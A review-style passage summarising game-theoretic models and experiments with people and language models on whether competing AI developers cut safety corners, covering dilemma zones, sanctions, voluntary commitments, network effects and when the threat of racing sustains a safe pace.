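Imitation leads to safety only at a higher level of risk. Against a rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe, an Always Safe developer gets half the prize in one case and nothing in the other. An Always Unsafe developer gets the whole prize or half of it, sooner, if it avoids a setback. Always Safe earns more on average only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where Unsafe play takes over even though all the developers would earn more if all were Safe. Above 78%, the risk is high enough for Safe play to spread on its own. Below 33%, Unsafe play takes over and also earns the developers more, so a rule forcing them to be Safe would lower their earnings, from about 69 per round to 51 at a risk of 10%.

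The lower threshold depends on how the model treats time. Two Always Unsafe developers share the same prize as two Always Safe ones but finish in two-thirds of the time, and the model compares average earnings per round. That comparison makes sense if a developer can start another equally valuable race as soon as one ends. If developers can win supremacy only once and its value does not depend on the date, two Safe developers expect more in total from the prize than two Unsafe ones at any risk above zero, so the zone where Unsafe play benefits the developers almost disappears. If developers copied whoever earned most in total, Unsafe play would still spread up to a risk of about 67%, so the dilemma would cover most of the range of risk.

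Adding developers widens the dilemma zone by raising its upper threshold, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. With N developers, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. It rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then takes the prize.

Reciprocity makes almost no difference in a near race. When an Always Unsafe developer faces a rival that retaliates, its average payoff falls only from 60.9 to 60.8, because it loses a little market income but keeps its lead and the prize. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, reports simulations in which Always Unsafe prevailed 81% of the time at a risk of 75%. Always Safe prevailed 10% of the time and Conditionally Safe 9%, so willingness to retaliate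 brought no advantage. At a risk of 90%, Always Unsafe disappeared and the other two each prevailed half the time.

Monitoring is equally weak because the model assumes that a developer caught taking shortcuts loses its income for the round but keeps its technical progress. Even a developer caught every time would still reach supremacy first. Han and colleagues also tried making detected developers lose their income for many later rounds, and found no change in the near race. A regulator that could bar an Unsafe developer from the prize would have much more influence than one limited to either of these penalties.

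Because near and far races differ so much, developers' beliefs about the distance could affect how they behave. Han and colleagues suggest that announcing that artificial general intelligence is imminent might speed up the race and lead developers to take fewer precautions. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, adds that believing there is a race can bring one about, even if there was none to begin with.

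### When supremacy is far off

In a far race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings, and developers live on market income. Speed then stops mattering to the comparison between mutual safety and mutual risk-taking, because two developers at the same speed split the market equally. If every developer is Safe, each earns b/2 − c per round. If every developer is Unsafe, each earns (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2. Mutual safety is better when

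p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²))

With a 10% chance of detection, this threshold is 49%. Always Safe displaces Always Unsafe only when the risk is above about 56%, but Conditionally Safe does so from about 25%. Conditionally Safe does better because it loses the market to an Unsafe rival for only one round and then competes at the same speed. When monitoring is weak, Conditionally Safe can therefore sustain safety at risks where Always Safe would lose.

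Some of this advantage comes from a questionable feature of the payoffs. A Conditionally Safe developer that meets an Always Unsafe one is itself Unsafe in every round but the first, yet the payoff formulas include no risk of a setback for it. Han and colleagues also analyze a version in which a setback destroys the rival's earnings as well. The Conditionally Safe developer then faces the same danger as the Always Unsafe one, so the threshold for Conditionally Safe rises from 25% to 49%, exactly where mutual safety becomes better for the developers. The threshold for Always Safe rises to about 70%, so reciprocity still helps, but over a narrower range.

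Better monitoring changes which safe strategy does best. If the chance of detection is 50%, an Always Safe developer often has the whole market to itself while its Unsafe rival earns nothing. Always Safe then displaces Always Unsafe whatever the risk of a setback, and a developer gains nothing by retaliating.

This can produce the reverse of the near-race dilemma. With a 50% chance of detection, mutual safety is better for the developers only when the risk of a setback exceeds 33%. At a risk of 10%, two Unsafe developers would each earn 1.35 per round and two Safe ones would each earn 1, but safety still takes over. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this zone should encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. They reach this recommendation because they measure social welfare as the developers' own average payoff.

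### Rewards, sanctions and promises

Because retaliation fails in a near race, later papers study other ways to discourage Unsafe play there. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let Safe developers change their rivals' speed. A Safe developer can slow a rival that was Unsafe in the previous round, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a Safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

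Sanctions reduce Unsafe play in the dilemma zone even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. If they are strong enough to stop both, neither reaches the prize, and punishers displace Always Unsafe developers throughout the zone. In most other social dilemmas that researchers have studied, punishment promotes cooperation only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. But when the risk is low, sanctions that slow the punisher little and the offender a lot also suppress Unsafe play, even though developers would earn more by taking the risk.

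Rewards avoid this problem but are harder to make effective. They help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If s is 1.5 and each reward adds 1 unit to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, rewarding developers displace Always Unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 67%. Always Safe developers do so only above 78%. Rewarders seldom last, because Always Safe developers accept the help without returning it. They still promote safety, because they displace Always Unsafe developers before being displaced by Always Safe ones. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

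Another approach sanctions only developers that break a promise. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree before a race to be Safe in every round. If either refuses, both may be Unsafe without penalty. If both agree and one is then Unsafe, its partner or an outside institution slows it down.

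A developer willing to commit can be Safe with a partner that also commits and Unsafe with one that refuses, so it does not have to concede the prize to an openly Unsafe rival. Commitments produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone and left developers free to take risks where risks were low. A regulator using commitments would not need to know in advance which zone a technology was in, but it would need to be able to detect broken promises and slow the offender before the race ended.

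### Unequal developers

In the original model, any developer can race against and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on a network where each one races against and copies only its neighbours. A regular grid, on which every developer has four neighbours, gives almost the same results as the original model. When the network is very unequal, with a few developers that have many connections and a large majority that have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in near races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

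Connections matter because each developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A well-connected Safe developer whose neighbours are mostly Safe gets a high total payoff, and many others imitate it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, most of the safety benefit disappeared. Diverse connections therefore promote safety in the model mainly by making some developers much more successful and influential than others.

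Cimpeanu and colleagues then fixed some developers permanently to Safe, starting with the best connected. In near races, fixing a small minority sharply reduced Unsafe play among the rest when the risk was in the dilemma zone, and reduced it much more gradually when the risk was low. In far races, fixing only the best-connected developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone play Safe. This happened even where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

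These results suggest that regulators could concentrate on the most influential developers. But the mechanism depends on a large population of smaller developers that copy the leaders. It applies less to a contest among a few leaders of similar size, where no developer has many imitators and each is mainly concerned with the others.

### Fixed payoffs and private setbacks

In the basic model, an Unsafe developer endangers only itself. Han and colleagues also study a version where setbacks hit rivals too, and find that the near-race thresholds do not change. A Safe developer that has lost the prize to an Unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose, so the extra danger barely changes its payoff. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. At a risk of 10% in the near race, developers each gain about 18 per round from being Unsafe together. If their shortcuts harm outsiders by more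 than 18 per developer per round, a rule that counts as over-regulation in the model would benefit society as a whole.

The market benefit is also the same in every round, regardless of how many developers share it or how advanced their products are. With b = 4 and c = 1, four Safe developers would spend their entire market income on precautions. In a far race among four or more developers, mutual safety could therefore never leave them better off than mutual risk-taking. Safety would be easier to afford if the market grew with the number or quality of products.

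In this model, a developer that is 50 steps ahead sells no more and works no faster than it did in the first round, so an early lead gives it no extra money or tools to extend that lead. Early Unsafe play is more valuable in models where payoffs grow with capability. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out the possibilities that repeated discoveries of unsafe behaviour might lengthen the time needed to reach supremacy, and that artificial general intelligence might require the results of several races with different time scales.

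### A few deliberate firms

Evolutionary selection naturally describes a large number of developers that repeatedly try strategies, see the results and copy whoever did best. But the leading AI companies are few, they plan ahead, and a race for supremacy might happen only once. In that case, they would have no completed races to learn from, and a firm that suffered a catastrophic setback could not switch to a better strategy afterwards.

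How much this objection matters depends on the risk. Suppose two rational firms in a near race choose once between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, with s = 1.5. When the risk is between 33% and 67%, each firm does better with Always Unsafe whatever the other chooses, so rational firms play Unsafe just as imitators do. Between 67% and 78%, each firm does best to match the other, as in a stag hunt. Imitation still leads to Unsafe play in this range, but rational firms that trusted each other could choose safety. Foresight could therefore lead firms to choose safety only in the upper quarter of the dilemma zone.

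Firms that plan ahead would not limit themselves to these strategies, however. In the model, a developer's setback risk depends on the share of rounds in which it is Unsafe, while even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. A firm that knew how many rounds remained could be Safe until the last one and then go Unsafe. In a race of 100 rounds at a risk of 60%, it would take the prize from a Safe rival with only a 0.6% chance of a setback, and the rival would have no time to respond. A rival that expected this would go Unsafe earlier. The three strategies in the original model exclude such timing, so we cannot infer from its results how early firms would go Unsafe.

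*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies its rival. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so developers can't plan for a known last round. When imitation strongly favours higher earners, Always Unsafe does best if the maximum risk is low, the new strategy does best if it is intermediate, and Conditionally Safe does best if it is high. Reciprocity matters more than in the original near race, although the reciprocators that do best at intermediate risk start with Unsafe.

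Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play this game, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends it to language models and more than two companies. These tests record players' choices instead of assuming that players imitate. Fudenberg and Koh also drop the imitation assumption, modeling two firms that plan ahead.

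## Experiments with people and language models playing the race

In the evolutionary models, developers copy whoever has earned more. Fernández Domingos and Han instead recorded what people chose when they played for money, and *Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same game to seven language models. People responded more clearly to a rival's last move than to the level of danger. There is much weaker evidence that falling behind led them to take more risks, the idea that gives the human experiment its title. Most of the language models individually behaved more uniformly than people did, but the models differed greatly from one another.

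### The rules and the stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played one race, representing a company that competed with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and participants did not know which round would be the last. The participant with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, each received half.

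Participants also earned a small income in every round. Playing Unsafe always earned 1.4 points more than playing Safe. It earned 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. These are the payoffs in Han and colleagues' original model when nobody detects shortcuts.

As in that model, the risk of a setback that wiped out all earnings grew with the share of rounds played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, so anyone who finished behind kept the income from every round, however often they had played Unsafe.

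The average earnings, in points, of participants who made the same choice in every round would be:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe participants earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt.

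Participants could also change their behaviour during the race. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A participant can also earn more by deliberately losing. When the maximum risk is 90%, a participant who matches an always Unsafe rival from the start earns 6.8 on average, while one who plays Safe once and then stays half a step behind earns 16.6.

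The game resembles competition between AI developers in that players can see their rival's last move, speed brings income before anyone wins, and nobody knows when the race will end. But players also see their exact risk of a setback, which no developer can know.

### The level of risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general attitude to risk to influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%.

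To measure attitudes to risk, each participant first chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* calculates a correlation of −0.015 between gamble risk and Unsafe play from the same data.

These are the experiment's most reliable results, because the researchers chose the tests in advance. They are strong evidence against a large difference between the two risk levels, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

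Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Participants in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in either of the other versions. However, they played on later dates, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that adjust for participants' backgrounds and for the fact that they played in pairs, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

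### Responding to a rival

After the registered tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Such exploratory findings need confirmation in new data, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some patterns that arose by chance.

People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and this was the clearest pattern. The main regressions estimate how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe). In the simplest regression that includes the previous round, a rival's Unsafe move has a coefficient of 0.863. This multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% probability of choosing Unsafe to 70%. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient is 0.607 for a participant who has just played Safe, which would raise a 50% probability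 to 65%.

The estimated strength of this effect depends on the statistical method. The registered analysis used a regression that lets each pair have its own general tendency to play Unsafe. It gives a coefficient of only 0.282, with a p-value of 0.057. If rivals' moves made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time. This regression may understate the effect, because players who respond to each other can create a shared tendency within the pair.

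The two methods also give different results for the effect of a participant's own last move. The main regressions show no clear effect, while in the registered one, people who had just played Unsafe had almost 50% lower odds of playing it again.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these coefficients as causal effects, since each move depends on everything both players did earlier. Still, the finding that players respond to rivals is more believable than an isolated exploratory finding, because researchers often find similar tit-for-tat behaviour in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* also includes a statistical model that predicts people's choices from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number, but its predictions are only slightly better than chance.

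### Fear of falling behind

The evidence on race position comes mainly from one coefficient, −0.296, which applies when both players have just chosen Safe. In that situation, each step a participant is behind raises the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The p-value is 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. Excluding participants' first moves from the regression shrinks the coefficient to −0.238 and raises the p-value to 0.113.

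In other situations the pattern weakens or reverses. In the same regression, participants who had played Unsafe seemed slightly more likely to play it again if they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, there is also weak evidence that participants who were ahead played Unsafe more often. The data therefore do not show that trailing participants generally took more risks than leading ones.

Participants could still fear falling behind despite these averages. People who like to play Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so and then keep playing it, which makes leaders look reckless. The experiment cannot easily separate the two effects, because position is a count of past choices. Being one step behind means the rival has played Unsafe two more times, and a participant would make the same choice whether they were retaliating for those moves or afraid of losing.

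The rules also give trailing participants a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Setbacks don't affect participants who are certain to lose, so they can collect an extra 1.4 points per round by playing Unsafe, without risk. A real developer that falls behind, however, can still suffer a damaging failure.

People's first moves only weakly predicted their later ones. Those who began with Unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, but this fell to 1.2 times and was no longer statistically significant once the regression included the previous round.

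### From participants to developers

The prize was worth £2, and the extra income from an Unsafe move was worth about 3p. People may choose casually when so little is at stake, or take risks because they enjoy winning. Executives have much more to lose and can ask specialists for advice. They also answer to investors and regulators, whom the game did not include.

A setback harmed only the participant who caused it, so the experiment cannot show whether people would take more care if others shared the danger. It also cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize. A comparison with people who developed a technology alone, or raced for a smaller prize, would test this directly.

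The wording of the instructions might have influenced people in either direction. The labels SAFE and UNSAFE could encourage caution, but the description of a race against a competitor could encourage speed. No version used neutral labels.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on a more realistic exercise, a role-playing game about the future of AI called Intelligence Rising, but its lessons come from the judgement of three facilitators rather than a controlled comparison.

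### An imitation model fitted to the choices

Fernández Domingos and Han also compared people's choices with their evolutionary model, which has Han and colleagues' three strategies and the one that plays Unsafe first and then copies its rival. According to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*, when imitation strongly favours higher earners, the model predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of maximum risk. People played Unsafe an average of 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

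Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model close to the data by making imitation very weak and random changes of strategy frequent. At their best-fitting value of β = 0.01, a player has a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more, not much above the 50% expected if earnings had no influence. If earnings had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common and half of all moves would be Unsafe. A noisy model can therefore come close to the human averages without explaining much about why people chose as they did.

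The model's one success was predicting a clearer difference at low risk. The researchers added the 10% version because of this prediction, and people in that version played Unsafe more often. But the fit compares the model with typical behaviour at each risk level, so it does not show that individual participants followed any of the four strategies. Participants also played only one race and had no successful players to copy. Since none of the strategies responds directly to race position, the fit adds no evidence that falling behind makes people take risks.

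### When speed costs money

Experiments on patent races, in which firms compete to complete an invention first, suggest that people who fall behind often slow down. None of the experiments described here includes a choice about safety, but several measure how effort changes with position in the race.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play ten races each, against a different randomly chosen rival each time. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20 currency units. In each round, players could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players invested, each received an extra point.

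In the longer races, players who were level with their rival bought an average of 1.65 points per round, leaders bought 1.47 and followers bought 0.84. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. In theory, a follower at least two points behind should give up. Followers moved closer to this with experience, investing less in the second half of each session whether they had begun with the longer or the shorter races. Participants in the AI race did not have this opportunity to learn.

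The difference in payoffs may explain why the two games give different results. Followers in a patent race pay for speed and recover the money only if they win, so giving up saves money. In the AI race, Unsafe moves raise income immediately, and their risk disappears if the player loses. Real developers face both kinds of incentive because skipping safety work saves money but buying more computing power is expensive. A developer that falls behind might therefore cut safety work, spending on capability, or both.

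Other patent-race experiments also find the strongest competition between players who are close together. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, intensified competition by lowering the profits of firms with equally advanced technology. Those firms then invested more to get ahead, while firms that were already behind invested less, especially when little time remained. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end, and found that in most of them one player eventually held a lasting lead.

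The evidence on leaders is less consistent. An earlier experimental paper, *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind.

Players may also cooperate early and compete later. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to develop a technology jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started with one ahead, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish.

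### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, each of seven language models played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The rules were the same as in the human experiment, including the rule that players who finish behind don't suffer setbacks. Five of the models came from OpenAI's nano and Google's Flash lines, which are cheaper and faster than the companies' largest models. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

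The five smaller models chose Unsafe at very different rates. The human figures below leave out the first round.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

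The Gemini models became more careful as the risk increased, but the two OpenAI models did not. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time overall and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, but Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two players who both do this do well, because mutual Unsafe play earns slightly more than mutual Safe play at 10% risk and far less at 90%.

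GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move was a weak predictor of its choices. In a statistical model that predicted choices from five facts about the race, that move accounted for 48% of the weight for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, the language model whose pattern came closest to the human one.

To compare how varied the players' behavior was, the study grouped players whose first five rounds followed similar paths. People appeared in all eleven groups, while all the Claude Opus 5 players fell into two and 95% of the GPT-5-nano players fell into three. Part of this difference is expected, since 340 different people should vary more than 60 players that all run on the same model. Still, simulating a race with many copies of one model would give a misleadingly uniform picture of how people behave.

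Instructions affected the models much more than measured attitudes to risk affected people. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the five models given this test. The results therefore describe how a model behaves under a particular prompt and do not show that it has a stable preference for safety or risk.

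It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The study's detailed comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller and older model than the seven in the main comparison. That model answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When the story around the game changed but the rules stayed the same, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. The main models may have understood the race better, but their choices alone are not enough to establish that.

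The study also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time as the number of companies rose, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added. The effect of adding competitors is hard to isolate because the companies divide a fixed market income, as in the original model, so each earns less per round when there are more of them.

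In these larger races, when the prompt gave no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. It played Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. The reversal does not show that leading made the model more reckless, because companies that often play Unsafe are more likely to be in front, as in the human experiment.

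## When the threat of future racing keeps rivals slow

People who played the race game tended to respond to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. Firms that expect this response might hold back to avoid provoking it. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this threat is enough to keep two profit-maximising firms at a safe pace without government help, a question raised by public calls in 2026 to slow AI development. The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the extra profit growth from speed. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, a leading firm has reason to hold back whatever its rival does. In between, the firms can either race or keep a safe pace, and each may keep a safe pace because it expects a race if it speeds up.

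### Speed, danger and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and it can change speed without penalty. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm on the threshold paces by moving at speed g, which keeps it there.

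A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster is zero until the leader passes the threshold, when it may jump. Each further step above the threshold adds no more risk than the one before.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β. When both firms race, each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, so profit grows at rate α − β. When both pace, profit grows at rate g(α − β). The firms discount later profits at a rate r, and a higher r means less patience.

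A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at rate x and faces a constant hazard h is worth 1/(r + h − x). Joint pacing on the threshold has no hazard, so it is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). The value of joint racing is harder to express because the hazard can rise as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value to the firms as the true, changing hazard does. Near-term danger affects it most, because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

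### Three levels of danger

The main result concerns two Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state. Under the racing strategy, a firm always races. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold stay there. The example has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
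| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race rather than pace. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. A firm can also secure the value of joint racing by itself. If it races and its rival goes slower, it faces the same danger and earns more, because the danger depends only on the leader. Joint pacing then cannot last, since either firm would gain by breaking away.

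Danger here is "low" only relative to profit growth. At a constant hazard rate of 0.4, firms that keep racing have a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and disaster is eventually certain.

The upper cutoff comes from the case where the leader is on the threshold and its rival races regardless. Slowing from speed 1 to speed g reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but avoids all danger until the rival catches up. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, even a brief slowdown benefits the leader, so always racing is no longer its best reply.

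The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, the profit growth each firm loses when the other races instead of pacing. Between the cutoffs, a leader gains by speeding up if its rival's path stays the same, but both firms lose if both speed up. If neither firm's progress hurt the other (β = 0), the cutoffs would be the same.

High danger rules out the racing strategy only because a Markov perfect equilibrium must be optimal in every state, including those where one firm is ahead. If the firms are exactly level and one slows down while the other keeps racing, the danger stays the same and the slower firm loses profit.

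### Both prefer to pace, but neither can do it alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. They set the slope so that the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and joint racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.345, so both firms prefer joint pacing.

Suppose one firm starts at the threshold and its rival starts 0.1 units behind. If the leader paces and the rival races, the gap closes at a rate of 0.5, so the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's gain depends on what happens after that.

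| The leader's plan | The rival's plan | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | Race forever | 0.3448 |
| Pace until level, then race | Race forever | 0.3396 |
| Pace throughout | Race until level, then pace | 0.370 |

If the leader slows down against a rival that always races, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, so it does better by racing from the start. Slowing down can lead to a better outcome for the leader only if the rival also stops racing once it catches up.

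However, the leader would not need much confidence in its rival. It loses about 0.005 if it slows down and the rival does not pace after catching up, and gains about 0.025 if the rival does. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace. This is the logic of the stag hunt, but with a lower threshold than the 50% in the earlier example.

### What a leader and a follower do

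Under the pacing strategy, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader chooses how far above the threshold to go, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. A leader already on the threshold may pace at once. If one firm breaks away from joint pacing, the other races after it. If the firm that broke away keeps racing, it gets only the value of joint racing. If it soon pauses and lets its rival catch up, both can return to pacing, but the firm that broke away earns no more than it would by pacing all along.

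A follower that hurries makes restraint easier for the leader. The wider the gap, the longer the leader must wait for its rival to catch up, so it may prefer to keep racing and hold its lead. A follower that slowed down as a gesture of goodwill could therefore make the leader less willing to slow down.

The pacing strategy also doesn't require firms to hold back from every starting point. If they are far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long and is so dangerous that they race forever. In the worked example, this happens when the firms are level with each other and more than about 0.6 units above the threshold. A pause starting at 0.6 units would last 1.2 units of time and carry a 90% chance of disaster. Even when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader that starts above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses.

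### Safety progress, hazard and patience

A higher hazard favours pacing, and so does faster progress in safety. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. This moves the example from the middle range to the range where racing is not an equilibrium. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous by keeping the threshold closer to the leader, but the reduction in racing's growth advantage outweighs this effect.

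Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, safety progress may never be fast enough to eliminate racing. As g approaches 1, firms that race barely pull ahead of the threshold, so racing becomes almost harmless. With the example's profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if each unit above the threshold adds less than 4 to the hazard. In the example, each unit adds about 6.4, so fast enough safety progress would rule racing out.

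Patience has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. The discount rate affects the values of pacing and racing in the same way, so the comparison depends only on hazard and growth. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, care required a discount factor of at least 0.5, because a defector gained before it suffered the consequences. Here a firm faces the risk as soon as it passes the threshold. Patience helps if the hazard rises with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the greater danger later in the race.

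### Why racing is a credible threat

A threat to race is credible only if the firm making it would still prefer to race when the time came, as it would in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α, racing is a best reply to a racing rival from every state, because a firm that holds back loses more in profit than it gains from a better chance of survival. Joint racing also gives each firm the lowest payoff it can receive in any equilibrium, so firms have no harsher credible threat.

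Firms can therefore sustain permanent joint pacing if and only if, at every point along the way, each values it at least as highly as joint racing. Grim trigger then sustains pacing, with permanent racing as the punishment. The result holds for many kinds of profit function, as long as each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by at least a minimum proportion. With the exponential profits used above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as the pacing strategy, so remembering past conduct doesn't let the firms pace at any lower level of danger.

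The hazard in the worked example rises without limit, so this proof does not cover the example. A constant hazard of 0.9 meets the condition and gives the same cutoffs and the same values for joint pacing and joint racing.

Once strategies can depend on history, outcomes other than pacing and racing are possible. With a constant hazard in the middle range, sufficiently patient firms can both earn more by taking turns to race while the other waits than they would by pacing. In the example, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would be enough. Each firm accepts a long wait because its next turn in front will be so profitable. Taking turns pushes the firms above the safety threshold, so they benefit from a risk that pacing would have avoided. As with the folk theorem, cooperation between the firms doesn't necessarily keep anyone else safe.

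Fudenberg and Koh also find conditions that hold in every equilibrium of this wider kind. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, level firms on the threshold always race. When r is greater than α and g is greater than one half, the probability of disaster by any given date has an upper limit. This is because a firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to survive, and paths that are too dangerous would give the firms less than that minimum.

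### How quickly a rival must notice

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. Real developers work on internal models before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between development and deployment. A model brings profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing therefore gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. If the rival then races too, it can stop the lead from growing but cannot close it.

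In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag does not exceed a critical value. The table gives this value for the example's profit and discount rates, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
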